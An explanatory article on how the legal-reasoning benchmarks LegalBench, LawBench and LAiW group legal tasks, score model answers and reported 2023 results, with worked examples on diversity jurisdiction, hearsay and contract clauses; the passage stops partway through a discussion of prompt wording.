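# Legal-reasoning benchmarks for language models: how LegalBench, LawBench and LAiW organise and score their tasks

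## How lawyers divide up legal reasoning, and how a benchmark turns it into tasks

A legal-reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of legal questions, with agreed answers and a rule for marking, that researchers use to compare language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT). The set is divided into tasks, each of which covers one kind of question and has its own instructions, examples and scoring rule. One task, for example, is to read a contract clause and say whether it lets one party inspect the other's books, and a benchmark may include hundreds of different clauses for that task. A taxonomy is the scheme the benchmark's makers use to group tasks. The grouping matters because they tend to average scores within each group. When someone reports that a model recalls rules badly but applies them well, they are using the taxonomy's categories.

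Benchmark makers can sort legal tasks by the type of reasoning required, such as spotting a legal issue or interpreting a clause. They can also sort them by task family, or the form of the answer: classification (pick a label from a list), extraction (copy the relevant words out of a document) or generation (write something new). A third way is to sort by legal system, since a question about theft in China and a question about a contract in New York fall under different laws. The contract-clause task, for example, is an interpretation task by reasoning type, a classification task by task family, and a US law task by legal system.

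Three of the best-known legal benchmarks appeared in 2023, and each took its main categories from outside computer science. LegalBench (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) uses the types of reasoning that a US lawyer would name. The other two test Chinese law. LAiW (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) follows the steps of a judge's syllogism, and LawBench (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses levels of learning from educational psychology. How varied a benchmark looks depends on how its tasks are grouped. LegalBench has six types of reasoning, but 155 of its 162 tasks belong to the same task family, in which the model chooses among given answers.

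### One lawsuit, cut three ways

Guha and colleagues explain their scheme with an invented company, BusinessMart. Amy sues it in a US federal court, relying on "diversity jurisdiction", the power of federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states. A corporation is a citizen of every state that has incorporated it and of the state where it has its "principal place of business". BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida, and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. The legal question is which state is its principal place of business.

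The governing rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010). Two Californians had sued the car-rental firm Hertz, which wanted the case in federal court and pointed to its headquarters in New Jersey. The lower courts compared how much business Hertz did in each state and concluded that it was a Californian company because it did significantly more there. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test and held that a corporation's principal place of business is its "nerve center", where its high-level officers "direct, control, and coordinate" its activities. This is normally the headquarters, provided it is more than an office where the board meets. Under the old test, BusinessMart might well have been considered a Texan company, so someone who doesn't know *Hertz* can reason sensibly from the facts and still get the answer wrong.

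American lawyers learn to set out such a problem as IRAC: Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion. The issue is where BusinessMart has its principal place of business. The rule is the *Hertz* test. Application means working out which facts matter under the rule and what follows from them. Here the chief executive is a high-level officer and runs the company from California. The conclusion is California, which follows almost automatically from the application. Where the facts are unclear or contested, reasonable lawyers may agree on the rule and still reach different conclusions. Guha and colleagues kept such cases out of LegalBench so that every question would have one correct answer.

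The legal syllogism is older and more compact. As Dai and colleagues describe it, the major premise is the relevant law, the minor premise is the information and evidence about the case, and the decision follows from the two together. For BusinessMart:

- Major premise: a corporation's principal place of business is the place from which its high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities.
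- Minor premise: BusinessMart's high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities from California.
- Conclusion: BusinessMart's principal place of business is in California.

The final step of this syllogism is pure logic, but most of the legal work goes into the minor premise. The facts of the case involve a chief executive, a board and a building. A person has to restate them in the rule's own terms, "directing, controlling and coordinating", before the conclusion follows.

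The remaining scheme, Bloom's taxonomy, comes from education rather than law. Starting in 1949, Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, gathered measurement specialists so that universities could share exam questions, each filed under the learning goal it measured (Krathwohl, *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, 2002). Their taxonomy, published in 1956 and revised in 2001, ranks six kinds of goal: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. LawBench keeps only the first three. Remembering means retrieving knowledge from long-term memory, understanding means working out the meaning of a message, and applying means carrying out a procedure in a given situation. On the BusinessMart problem, a model would have to remember the *Hertz* test, understand its terms and the facts, and apply the test to the company.

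Set side by side, the schemes divide the same reasoning like this:

| Piece of reasoning | IRAC | Legal syllogism | Levels of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing that the case turns on BusinessMart's principal place of business | Issue | No place of its own | Understanding |
| Producing the *Hertz* test | Rule | Major premise | Remembering |
| Seeing the chief executive and board as officers who run the company from California | Application | Minor premise | Understanding or applying |
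| Answering "California" | Conclusion | Conclusion | Applying |

The syllogism has no step for finding the question, because it starts once somebody knows which premises to look for. The schemes are harder to match in the third row. If a model knows the *Hertz* test but answers "Texas" because it takes sales managers to be the high-level officers, a marker using IRAC would call that a failure of application. A marker using the syllogism would say the model got a premise wrong and then reasoned validly from it. On the levels of learning, the error could count as a failure to understand the phrase "high level officers" or as a failure to apply the rule, and the definitions don't settle which.

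The levels of learning and the syllogism also differ in how they treat a question that includes the rule. If the prompt quotes *Hertz*, the model doesn't have to remember the rule, so the lowest level of learning no longer applies. The syllogism still has its major premise, but the examiner has supplied it.

The schemes also differ in what their order means. IRAC lists steps in the order a lawyer works through them, without implying that later steps are harder. Bloom's levels run from simple to complex, and in the 1956 version each was a prerequisite for the next. The 2001 revision relaxed this requirement. Krathwohl points out that explaining something, which counts as understanding, can be more complex than carrying out a routine procedure, which counts as applying. An "apply" question may therefore not be harder than an "understand" question, even for schoolchildren, and a benchmark that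 borrows these labels needs evidence from its own data to support the ranking.

### Common law and civil law

IRAC developed in American law schools, while the LAiW and LawBench papers both describe their benchmarks as suited to Chinese courts, so the difference between the two main legal traditions matters here. Courts in common-law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, rely heavily on earlier decisions. Courts in civil-law systems, which cover most of continental Europe and Latin America and much of Asia, reason chiefly from codes and statutes.

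*Legal Traditions*, a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, illustrates how common-law and civil-law judges would approach the same problem. Police want to search a man's personal profile on the family computer, and his mother has consented. A common-law judge who finds no earlier case on the point looks for a comparable one. The judge reasons that the computer is like a house and the profile is like a room in it. Earlier decisions let police search an unlocked room along with the house. A password is like a lock, so if the profile has one, the police may not simply search it. A civil-law judge consults the legal code and in most cases stops there. If the code is silent or ambiguous, the judge turns to what legal scholars have written, and relies on earlier decisions only where a consistent series of them exists.

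The legal tradition affects what a benchmark ought to test. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) observe in *TW-LegalBench*, a benchmark of Taiwanese law, that common-law questions tend to reward comparison with precedents, whereas civil-law questions depend on the exact wording of a statute and on its amendments. A model that has learned an old version of an article can reason well and still apply a rule that is no longer in force.

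The common-law and civil-law traditions differ only in degree, and more in where a lawyer looks first than in how the lawyer thinks afterwards. *Hertz* is a precedent about what four words in a statute mean, and part of the U.S. Supreme Court's argument is that Congress wrote "place" in the singular. Few continental judges would find that way of arguing foreign. Most common-law countries have codes, and the Federal Judicial Center notes that some civil-law countries, including Brazil, have begun to treat judicial decisions as authority. China has moved in the same direction. Its Supreme People's Court has published "Guiding Cases" for lower courts to follow since 2011, and since 2020 judges have had to search for similar past cases in certain kinds of dispute. The comparative-law textbook behind the *Excerpt From Chapter 1 for The Civil Law Tradition* even denies that there is a single civil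 law system, and describes many national systems with a family resemblance. Schemes for dividing up legal reasoning are also used across traditions. According to *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark called MSLR applies IRAC to real judicial decisions.

### How a benchmark keeps score

Whichever taxonomy a benchmark uses, the scoring method depends on the task family. The obvious score for classification is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose that 10 of 100 contract clauses grant a right to audit and 90 do not. A model that answers "no" every time scores 90% without finding a single audit clause. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each answer class. This model gets 100% on the "no" clauses and 0% on the "yes" clauses, so its balanced accuracy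 is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing. A second model that finds 8 of the 10 audit clauses and correctly rejects 72 of the other 90 gets 80% on both measures, which places it below the first model on accuracy but well above it on balanced accuracy.

When a question has several correct answers at once, benchmark makers usually turn to F1. Suppose a court applied four articles of a criminal code, and a model, reading the same facts, names five articles, three of them correct. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 3/5 or 0.6. Its recall, the share of the right answers that it found, is 3/4 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

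F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by listing every article. If a code has 400 articles and four are correct answers, a model that lists them all has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average of these is about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02.

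Free text is harder to score. ROUGE scores measure how much a generated text's wording overlaps with a reference text. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Researchers often combine precision and recall here too, as in F1. For example, the reference answer might be "the tenant must pay the rent", which has six words. One model writes "the tenant must not pay the rent", which is wrong. All six reference words appear in order among its seven, so recall is 6/6, precision is 6/7, and the ROUGE-L score is about 0.92. Another model writes "rent is due from the lessee", which is correct but scores only about 0.17 because it shares just one word in order with the reference.

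The example is contrived, but the weakness is real, and it matters in law, where a single "not" can decide a case. ROUGE is most suitable when the exact wording matters, as when a model has to recite an article of a statute. It is a poor measure of the quality of legal advice, which two good lawyers would phrase differently. The alternative is for a person with legal training to read every answer, as Guha and colleagues did for LegalBench's explanations of how a rule applies. This is slow, and they graded only three models this way.

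Scores also depend on how researchers prompt the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the question, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few worked examples with their answers. LAiW is zero-shot, Fei and colleagues ran LawBench both zero-shot and with one example, and LegalBench's prompts contain between zero and eight examples. LegalBench's number was limited partly by space, because some questions contain company disclosures of one or two pages, and several of those would not fit in a prompt for the models of 2023. An example can show the form of the expected answer as well as something about the law, so few-shot and zero-shot scores on the same questions do not measure quite the same thing.

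### Collections and bar exams before 2023

Neither kind of prompting changes the model itself, which separates these benchmarks from their predecessors. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes an earlier period in which legal researchers worked with one dataset per task, such as CUAD for contract clauses and CaseHOLD for the holdings of US cases. LexGLUE (2022) collected several datasets on EU and US law and grouped them by task. These datasets suited models that developers trained separately on each task with many labelled examples. Legal labels are expensive because lawyers have to write them. Few-shot prompting needs only a handful, and Guha and colleagues say this freed them to put their effort into making many different tasks.

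Bar exams offered another way to test models, without the need for new labels. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4, prompted zero-shot, passed the American bar exam with a score above the human average. Later tests have used harder exams. Chen and colleagues gave 13 models, the newest from late 2025, the essay questions from Taiwan's judicial and bar examinations. The best reached the pass mark for lawyers, which 11% of candidates reach, but not the mark for judges and prosecutors, which 1 to 2% reach.

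Guha and colleagues had three criticisms of existing legal benchmarks. Most tested models trained for each task, and so did not measure the ability that had excited lawyers, which was performing many different tasks from a short prompt. Bar exams do not always resemble the work for which lawyers would use a model, as Fei and colleagues also point out. And existing benchmarks grouped everything that involved legal text under "legal reasoning", which lawyers consider "a broad umbrella term encompassing many distinct types of reasoning".

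The first complaint is out of date, since nearly every new benchmark now works by prompting, but the last still applies, and better scores don't resolve it. A bar exam groups its questions by area of law, such as contracts, evidence and torts. A candidate who fails the evidence questions may not know the hearsay rule, or may know it but misapply it, and gets the same mark either way. A law firm deciding whether to let a model draft advice would want to know which problem the model has, because the firm can supply a missing rule in the prompt.

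## LegalBench: six types of legal reasoning

Guha and colleagues designed LegalBench to score a model's knowledge of a rule separately from its ability to apply it. Some tasks check whether a model can produce a rule from memory. Others put the rule in the prompt and check whether the model reaches the right outcome. The benchmark covers six types of legal reasoning. Four of them (issue-spotting, rule-recall, rule-application and rule-conclusion) follow the steps of IRAC. The other two, interpretation and rhetorical understanding, are skills that lawyers use all the time but that fit IRAC poorly. Interpretation means working out what a document allows or requires, and rhetorical understanding means recognising how a legal argument works. Guha and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete.

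### Spotting the issue and recalling the rule

In an issue-spotting task, the model must determine whether a described situation raises a particular legal question, involves a particular area of law or matters to a particular party. In `learned_hands_benefits`, for example, the model must classify whether a post from a legal-advice forum on Reddit discusses public benefits and social services. In one post, a person who gets support from social services wonders why they have asked for twelve months of bank information. The correct answer for this post is yes.

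The labels come from Learned Hands, an online game that the Stanford Legal Design Lab and the Suffolk LIT Lab built for law students and lawyers. Players read a post and answer yes, no or skip to whether it involves a given kind of issue. A label becomes final once enough votes agree. There are 16 categories, including housing, immigration, divorce and traffic, and a post can belong to several. For example, a tenant whose landlord threatens eviction because the police came to a domestic-violence call has both a housing problem and a family problem. LegalBench treats each category as a separate yes/no task.

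The Learned Hands tasks resemble intake work at a legal-aid office, where someone has to make sense of an untidy story before anyone can help. They are narrower than what law schools mean by issue-spotting. Guha and colleagues define an issue as either a specific legal question that the facts leave open or an area of law that the facts involve, and the Learned Hands tasks cover only areas of law. Labelling the BusinessMart dispute "courts", for example, does not identify the question that decides the case, which is where the company has its principal place of business. The prompt also names the area to look for, so the model never has to identify an issue unprompted.

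One issue-spotting task, `corporate_lobbying`, comes from a different source. The input is the title and summary of a bill in the US Congress and a company's description of itself, and the model classifies the bill by whether it may be relevant to the company. A bill that makes federal employees fly coach, for example, is relevant to Alaska Air Group.

In rule-recall tasks, the model has to supply the law. The task `rule_qa` has 50 handwritten questions like those in law-school courses. For one question, the model must name the four requirements for certifying a class action (a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of many) under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which are numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy. Other questions cover where a rule is codified or which factors a court weighs. The model answers in its own words, and a person with legal training compares the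 answer with a key.

There are four other rule-recall tasks. Two use sentences from federal appeals-court opinions published after January 1, 2023, a date chosen so that most models of the time would not have trained on them. In one, the model identifies the case that supports the sentence, and in the other it determines whether a given case does. A third has yes/no questions about New York's ethics rules for judges.

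The last, `international_citizenship_questions`, is much larger, with 9,310 questions that a script converted to yes/no form from a survey of citizenship law in 190 countries. The conversion was sometimes flawed. For example, one question asks which residence conditions Denmark sets for acquiring citizenship, and the expected answer is "Yes". A model that listed the conditions correctly would get no credit. Three of the five rule-recall tasks accept yes/no answers, so a model can earn part of its score by guessing, which is harder when it has to write out the rule.

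### Reaching the outcome and explaining it

A rule-conclusion prompt contains a rule and a set of facts, and the model returns the legal outcome. In `ucc_v_common_law`, the rule is that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a standard set of commercial laws, governs the sale of goods (moveable, tangible things), while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. In one example, Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, and the model must say which body of law applies. The answer is the UCC, but if Bob had agreed to repair the bike for Alice, it would be the common law.

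The 100 contracts in this task are all clear cases. The task omits mixed contracts, such as one in which Alice sells a bike and also promises to inflate its tires every week for a month. Most US courts would have to decide whether the sale or the service was the main purpose of such a contract, and a client would be more likely to need a lawyer for it.

Six of the twelve rule-conclusion tasks test diversity jurisdiction, a ground for suing in federal court. No plaintiff may share a state with any defendant, and more than $75,000 must be at stake. A plaintiff may add up several claims against the same defendant, but two plaintiffs may not pool theirs. In one question, Noah of Idaho and Elijah of Connecticut each sue Theodore of Wyoming for $57,000 on one claim and $16,000 on another. Each plaintiff's total is $73,000, so there is no jurisdiction. A model that pooled the two plaintiffs' claims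 would get $146,000 and wrongly conclude that there is. In another question with the same structure, the claims are $57,000 and $20,000, so each plaintiff's total is $77,000 and the court has jurisdiction.

A computer program generated these questions by varying the names, claims and amounts. People wrote the questions for the other six tasks, which include `ucc_v_common_law`, a task on trademarks and one on hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement introduced at trial to prove that what it asserts is true. The hearsay questions fall into five groups, each testing a different part of that definition. One group covers gestures. If Angela testifies that Albert shook his head when she asked whether he had bought a knife, her testimony is hearsay, because shaking one's head counts as a statement. A model that fails mainly in this group is probably not treating gestures as statements. The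 groups are too small for firm statistics, and the smallest has 12 questions.

Rule-application uses the same twelve tasks. The difference is that the prompt tells the model to explain its reasoning, and a person with legal training grades the explanation on two criteria. It is correct if it contains no errors. Guha and colleagues look for five kinds: misstating the rule, misstating the facts, giving the wrong outcome, faulty logic and faulty arithmetic. It contains analysis if it draws the inferences from the facts that lead to the outcome. They illustrate the grading with three answers about Alice's bike:

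| The model's reasoning | Correct? | Contains analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| The common law governs the sale, because it governs all goods | No | No |
| The UCC governs the sale, because it governs all goods | Yes | No |
| The UCC governs the sale, because a bike is a good and the UCC governs all goods | Yes | Yes |

The middle answer is entirely true, but it never connects the rule to the bike, so it lacks the minor premise of the legal syllogism. Guha and colleagues added the analysis criterion after they found that models often restated the rule and ignored the facts. An incorrect explanation also fails on analysis, so a model's analysis score can't exceed its correctness score.

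Grading explanations catches mistakes that grading only the outcome would miss. In one diversity jurisdiction question, Sophia of Nebraska sues Ava of Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, correctly answered that the court had no jurisdiction, since the amount is too small. But it also wrote that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, which gets the rule backwards. The answer earns full credit on rule-conclusion but is incorrect on rule-application. If Sophia had sued for $340,000, the same error would have produced the wrong outcome.

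The graders sampled 30 questions from each diversity task and used every question in the other six tasks, for a total of roughly 600 explanations per model. They worked from an answer guide that lists the inferences each explanation needs and the common errors. Guha and colleagues have released the guide so that others can grade in the same way.

### Reading documents and arguments

In interpretation tasks, the model receives a legal text and must extract information from it, answer a question about it or categorise it. In `cuad_audit_right`, the model must decide whether a single contract clause lets one party audit the other's books, records or premises. One clause gives a party the right to access an information system at all times and to retrieve and analyse the files on it. The correct answer is yes, although the clause does not contain the word "audit".

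Other interpretation tasks use merger agreements, privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and websites' terms of service. For `consumer_contracts_qa`, a lawyer wrote 200 yes/no questions about the terms of the 20 most-visited US websites, such as whether a person may accept payment for writing a Wikipedia article if they disclose who is paying. The lawyer then reworded each question to make it harder to read. Comparing a model's answers to the two versions shows whether the model depends on easy phrasing.

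In rhetorical-understanding tasks, the model usually has to identify the role of a passage from a judicial opinion or the kind of argument it contains. In `definition_classification`, it must classify whether a sentence from a US Supreme Court opinion defines a term. For example, a sentence that explains "to animadvert" by quoting the Oxford English Dictionary counts as a definition. In other tasks, the model must identify whether a sentence overrules an earlier case, or whether a paragraph states the facts, a rule or the court's analysis.

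The rhetorical task `scalr` gives the model a question that the Supreme Court agreed to decide and five one-sentence summaries of rulings. The model must pick the ruling that answers the question. The four wrong summaries were chosen because their wording closely resembles the question's, so the model can't find the answer by topic alone.

The boundaries between types are less clear than the names imply. One interpretation task quotes a tax provision under which people who are legally separated under a decree of divorce do not count as married. Alice and Bob separated under such a decree in September 2017, and the task is to determine whether the provision applies to Alice for 2018. The prompt contains a rule and some facts, and the model returns an outcome, as it does for Alice's bike. The same is true of a companion task on the amount of tax owed and a task on whether an insurance policy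 covers a claim. Moving these three tasks to rule-conclusion would increase that type from twelve tasks to fifteen but barely change interpretation, which has 118.

### An open call and recycled datasets

In August 2022 the organisers published a call for tasks and publicised it through mailing lists and conferences on computational law. They asked legal professionals for tasks that either measured an interesting reasoning skill or reflected a practical use of language models. They then checked the submissions for legal accuracy. The contributors included practising lawyers, law professors and researchers in computational law, and they are among the paper's 40 authors.

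LegalBench mixes tasks chosen because they are interesting with tasks chosen because they are useful. The diversity tasks are included as exercises in reasoning. According to their descriptions, lawyers are extremely unlikely ever to use a model for them, and first-year law students should get them all right. The clause tasks imitate work that firms already pay for, so a lawyer choosing a contract-review tool has good reason to look at those scores first.

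The tasks draw on 36 sources. Some of these are datasets that legal scholars had assembled for their own research and never released. In the summer of 2015, for example, one group collected the statements that roughly 400 companies had made, as California law requires, about slavery and human trafficking in their supply chains. For each of five required topics, research assistants recorded whether a statement covered the topic and whether it followed the state's recommended practice. These ten yes/no questions became ten LegalBench tasks. Contributors also wrote new tasks for the benchmark.

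But most tasks are adapted from older public datasets. The largest source is CUAD, a set of 500 contracts in which lawyers labelled up to 41 types of clause. Its creators estimated that this annotation was worth about $2 million, which helps explain why people reuse it. In the original task, a model had to find the relevant words in a contract that might be more than a hundred pages long. The models of 2022 could read only a few pages at once, so Guha and colleagues turned 38 of the clause types into separate yes/no tasks. In each task, half the clauses belong to the type in question, and the rest are chosen at random from other types.

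This removes the search, which is a large part of contract review, and makes the clause much more common than it would be in practice. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 clauses grant an audit right, and that a model is right 90% of the time both on those clauses and on the rest. It would find 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flag 99 others, and a lawyer would have to read all 108. The same model looks much more useful on a task where half the clauses grant an audit right. Because the wrong clauses are selected at random, many will also be about something quite different, such as insurance or the governing law, so there may be few near misses like those in `scalr`.

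Reusing public data also increases the risk of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. According to Guha and colleagues' list of which tasks were already online, 101 of the 162 come from previously published datasets, and another 29 were original to the project but had already appeared online. The remaining 32 were new to the web, but they have been public since 2023.

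### How the tasks are distributed

In their list of tasks by type, Guha and colleagues count 17 for issue-spotting, 5 for rule-recall, 12 for rule-conclusion, 118 for interpretation and 10 for rhetorical understanding, a total of 162. Rule-application adds none because it reuses the rule-conclusion tasks. The list includes the names of only 114 interpretation tasks, but the other four are in the appendix.

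Shortly before that list, however, the same paper has 16 issue-spotting tasks, 16 for rule-conclusion and 119 for interpretation, with the other two types unchanged. Those numbers add up to 166. When Guha and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, they kept the numbers that don't add up and left the list by type out of the main text. The first set is the one to use, since it matches both the total and the individual tasks. The appendix also makes it possible to count the sources behind each type, and these come to 36, as they should:

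| Type | Tasks | Share of tasks | Sources | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | 10% | 2 | Learned Hands (16 tasks) |
| Rule-recall | 5 | 3% | 4 | Citations in appeals-court opinions (2) |
| Rule-conclusion and rule-application | 12 | 7% | 7 | Diversity jurisdiction (6) |
| Interpretation | 118 | 73% | 15 | CUAD (38) |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | 6% | 8 | Supreme Court definitions and methods of reading statutes (2 each) |

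Almost three quarters of LegalBench's tasks test interpretation. Two sources, CUAD and a set of merger agreements called MAUD, supply 72 of the 118 interpretation tasks, or 44% of the whole benchmark. Guha and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how common such documents are and how much money depends on them. That is a fair reason to include many contract tasks, but it means that the number of tasks in a type is a poor guide to its importance to lawyers.

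The imbalance matters less to readers who see a separate score for each type of reasoning, but not every paper reports the scores that way. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models that Thomson Reuters developed for legal and other professional work, gives each model a single LegalBench score in its main comparison. A law firm can't tell from that score whether a model is weak on rules or on contracts.

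### Limits the authors acknowledge

Guha and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench mostly leaves out long texts. The contracts in `ucc_v_common_law` average 21 words and the supply-chain statements about 500, whereas real contracts and statutory codes can run to hundreds of pages. The one large exception is the tax calculation task, whose prompts average about 12,000 words because they include nine sections of simplified tax law. Whoever runs the test has to shorten these prompts to fit the model. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the tax owed.

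All the questions are in English, and most concern US law. The exceptions include the citizenship questions, a task on decisions of the Tax Court of Canada and one on contract terms that European law may treat as unfair. Guha and colleagues think their six types could also describe tasks from other legal systems, but LegalBench has too few foreign tasks to provide much evidence either way. It also doesn't test reasoning by analogy from earlier cases, a surprising gap in a benchmark of mostly American law.

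LegalBench also leaves out questions on which reasonable lawyers disagree, though its insurance task allows ambiguity as an answer. Crowd workers, who were not chosen for any legal training, read a policy and a claim and said whether the policy covered the claim. If no answer had a clear majority, the label became "It's ambiguous". In one such claim, a car salesman has a policy that excludes identity theft connected with his business, and hackers break into his home network and take out loans in his name. A model gets credit for answering that the policy is ambiguous, but this label reflects how ordinary people read the policy, and a court might disagree with them.

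The last limit is that LegalBench tests the steps of legal reasoning separately and on unrelated material. On a law exam, by contrast, a student finds the issue, states the rule and applies it to the same facts, and each step depends on the one before. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of these three steps. It would get all three right in 90% of cases if its failures all fell on the same cases, but in only 70% if they never coincided. The separate scores are compatible with either result, so they don't show how often the model would solve a client's whole problem.

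### Whether a few sources can represent a skill

Of LegalBench's six categories, issue-spotting is the least convincing as a measure of a general skill. Sixteen of its 17 tasks, the Learned Hands tasks, use posts from one forum, labels from one game and the same form of question. Guha and colleagues warn that this skews the average. GPT-3.5 did better than Anthropic's early model Claude-1 on 12 of these 16 tasks but worse on the remaining task, `corporate_lobbying`. This reversal is a reason to doubt that the forum posts show which model is better at spotting issues in general, though a single task can't show that either.

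The Learned Hands tasks cover a wide range of ordinary legal problems in language close to what clients write, so a model that does well on them has a skill that legal-aid offices could use. That skill may not be issue-spotting in the lawyer's sense, however. Guha and colleagues also sort their tasks by the categories that computer scientists use, and there all 17 issue-spotting tasks are topic classification, which means deciding whether a text is about a given subject. The 38 CUAD tasks, which lawyers would call interpretation, fall into the same category. A model could therefore score well on issue-spotting because it is good at recognising topics, and LegalBench has no other kind of issue-spotting task that would show whether this is the case.

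Rule-recall does better on this point, since its tasks are exactly those that computer scientists would classify as tests of knowledge. However, its coverage is limited. Good results on New York judicial ethics and the citizenship laws of 190 countries don't imply that a model knows Ohio's landlord-tenant law, because knowing one rule is little help in recalling another. Half the rule-conclusion tasks use a single rule. The other half use six more, which require different abilities, from judging what a brand name suggests to recognising a gesture as a statement. If a model did well on all seven rules, it would be reasonable to expect it to manage an eighth of similar difficulty.

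Interpretation and rhetorical understanding draw on more sources, so their scores depend less on the quirks of any one dataset, as long as the contract tasks don't outweigh the rest. A new source would improve issue-spotting more than another hundred forum posts would. The most useful addition would be a set of stories in which the model has to name the legal problems itself, with no list of areas to choose from.

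## LegalBench scores, and how they depend on the averaging

Guha and colleagues tested 20 language models on LegalBench when they released it in August 2023. Three were commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's Claude-1), and the other 17 were open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Every model except Claude-1 received the same prompts, which contained zero to eight worked examples. Claude-1's prompts added tags around the examples and sometimes a list of the permitted answers, because its replies were otherwise hard to score. All 20 models are now long out of date, but the study is still useful because it breaks the scores down by type, by task and sometimes by kind of question.

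### The 2023 results

GPT-4 had the highest average in all five types that Guha and colleagues scored for every model. These are its averages, with those of the other commercial models and the strongest of the open ones, Google's Flan-T5-XXL:

| Type | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 | Flan-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Rule-recall | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 | 36.0 |
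| Rule-conclusion | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 63.3 |
| Interpretation | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 70.7 |

All four models did worst on rule-recall. Three of the five rule-recall tasks are yes/no, so a model that guessed on those and failed the other two completely would still average about 30. This makes GPT-4's average of 59.2 less impressive than it looks. Claude-1 averaged close to GPT-4 and beat it on three of the five tasks.

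Flan-T5-XXL has only 11 billion parameters, but it did better than GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 at issue-spotting and rhetorical understanding. It trailed Claude-1 most on rule-recall and GPT-3.5 most on rule-conclusion, where a model has to work through several steps to reach an outcome.

GPT-4 also scored highest on the hand-graded rule-application tasks. Its explanations were correct 82.2% of the time and contained analysis 79.7% of the time. The figures were 61.4% and 59.0% for Claude-1, and 58.5% and 44.2% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 reached the right outcome about equally often on these tasks, but GPT-3.5 was much less likely to explain how the facts led to it.

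Both models' marks for correct explanations were 18 to 20 points below their rule-conclusion scores. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differed and the grader read only a sample of the diversity questions, but the gap is large. Some explanations included the claim that $50,000 is more than $75,000. Another, from Claude-1, relied on a bike-shop owner being domiciled in Louisiana, which was not among the facts given.

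### What an average hides

Scores differ widely between tasks of the same type. On the 38 interpretation tasks where the model must decide whether a contract clause is of a given kind, all three commercial models averaged at least 88%. The merger-agreement tasks also count as interpretation, but they have longer texts and multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 averaged 47.8% on them. Its average interpretation score of 75.2 is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles merger agreements.

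Scores also vary within a single task, as the five groups of hearsay questions show:

| Kind of evidence | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct that communicates nothing | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Statement made in court | 14 | 57% | 93% |
| Standard hearsay | 29 | 97% | 97% |
| Gesture that communicates something | 12 | 33% | 75% |
| Statement not offered for its truth | 20 | 25% | 45% |

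The last group is the hardest. Suppose a lawyer has to prove that Albert was alive at noon, and a witness testifies that Albert said at noon that it was raining. The remark is not hearsay, because it shows that Albert was alive whether or not it was raining. GPT-4 got 9 of the 20 questions of this kind right, slightly worse than chance, but 28 of the 29 standard cases. A model would produce this pattern if it called almost any out-of-court remark hearsay, regardless of what the remark was meant to prove.

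Across all the groups, GPT-4 answered 78 of 94 hearsay questions correctly, or 83%. More than two thirds of its errors were in the last group, which the overall score doesn't show. That group is small enough that one more correct answer would have raised its score by five points, but a gap between 97% and 45% is still unlikely to be chance.

The trademark task shows something similar. The model sorts product names by how distinctive they are, from generic names to made-up words. GPT-4 got every generic and every made-up name right, but only 72% of names that describe the product and 70% of names that merely suggest something about it. For example, "Trim" for nail clippers is descriptive because it says what they do, but Claude-1 called it suggestive. GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 on descriptive names but got only 38% of suggestive ones right, so GPT-4's improvement was concentrated in part of the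 task.

### How much the prompt matters

Guha and colleagues also varied the prompts. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 some of the rule-conclusion tasks in two zero-shot versions. One version only named the rule, for instance by asking whether the facts gave rise to diversity jurisdiction, while the other explained what the rule requires.

Spelling out the rule helped considerably on the trademark task, the task about sales and services, and two of the diversity tasks. On the others it made little difference or hurt performance. Guha and colleagues suggest that the model may already have learned some of the rules from its training data, or that the facts may have been too hard for it even when the rule was given. The scores alone don't show which explanation applies, and the two call for different remedies.

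Another experiment compared technical and plain-language instructions on five tasks. The technical wording came from the instructions that legally trained annotators had used to label the data. GPT-3.5 did better with plain language on four tasks, by up to 21 points of balanced accuracy, but substantially worse on the fifth, which was about whether a party may keep confidential information after an agreement ends.

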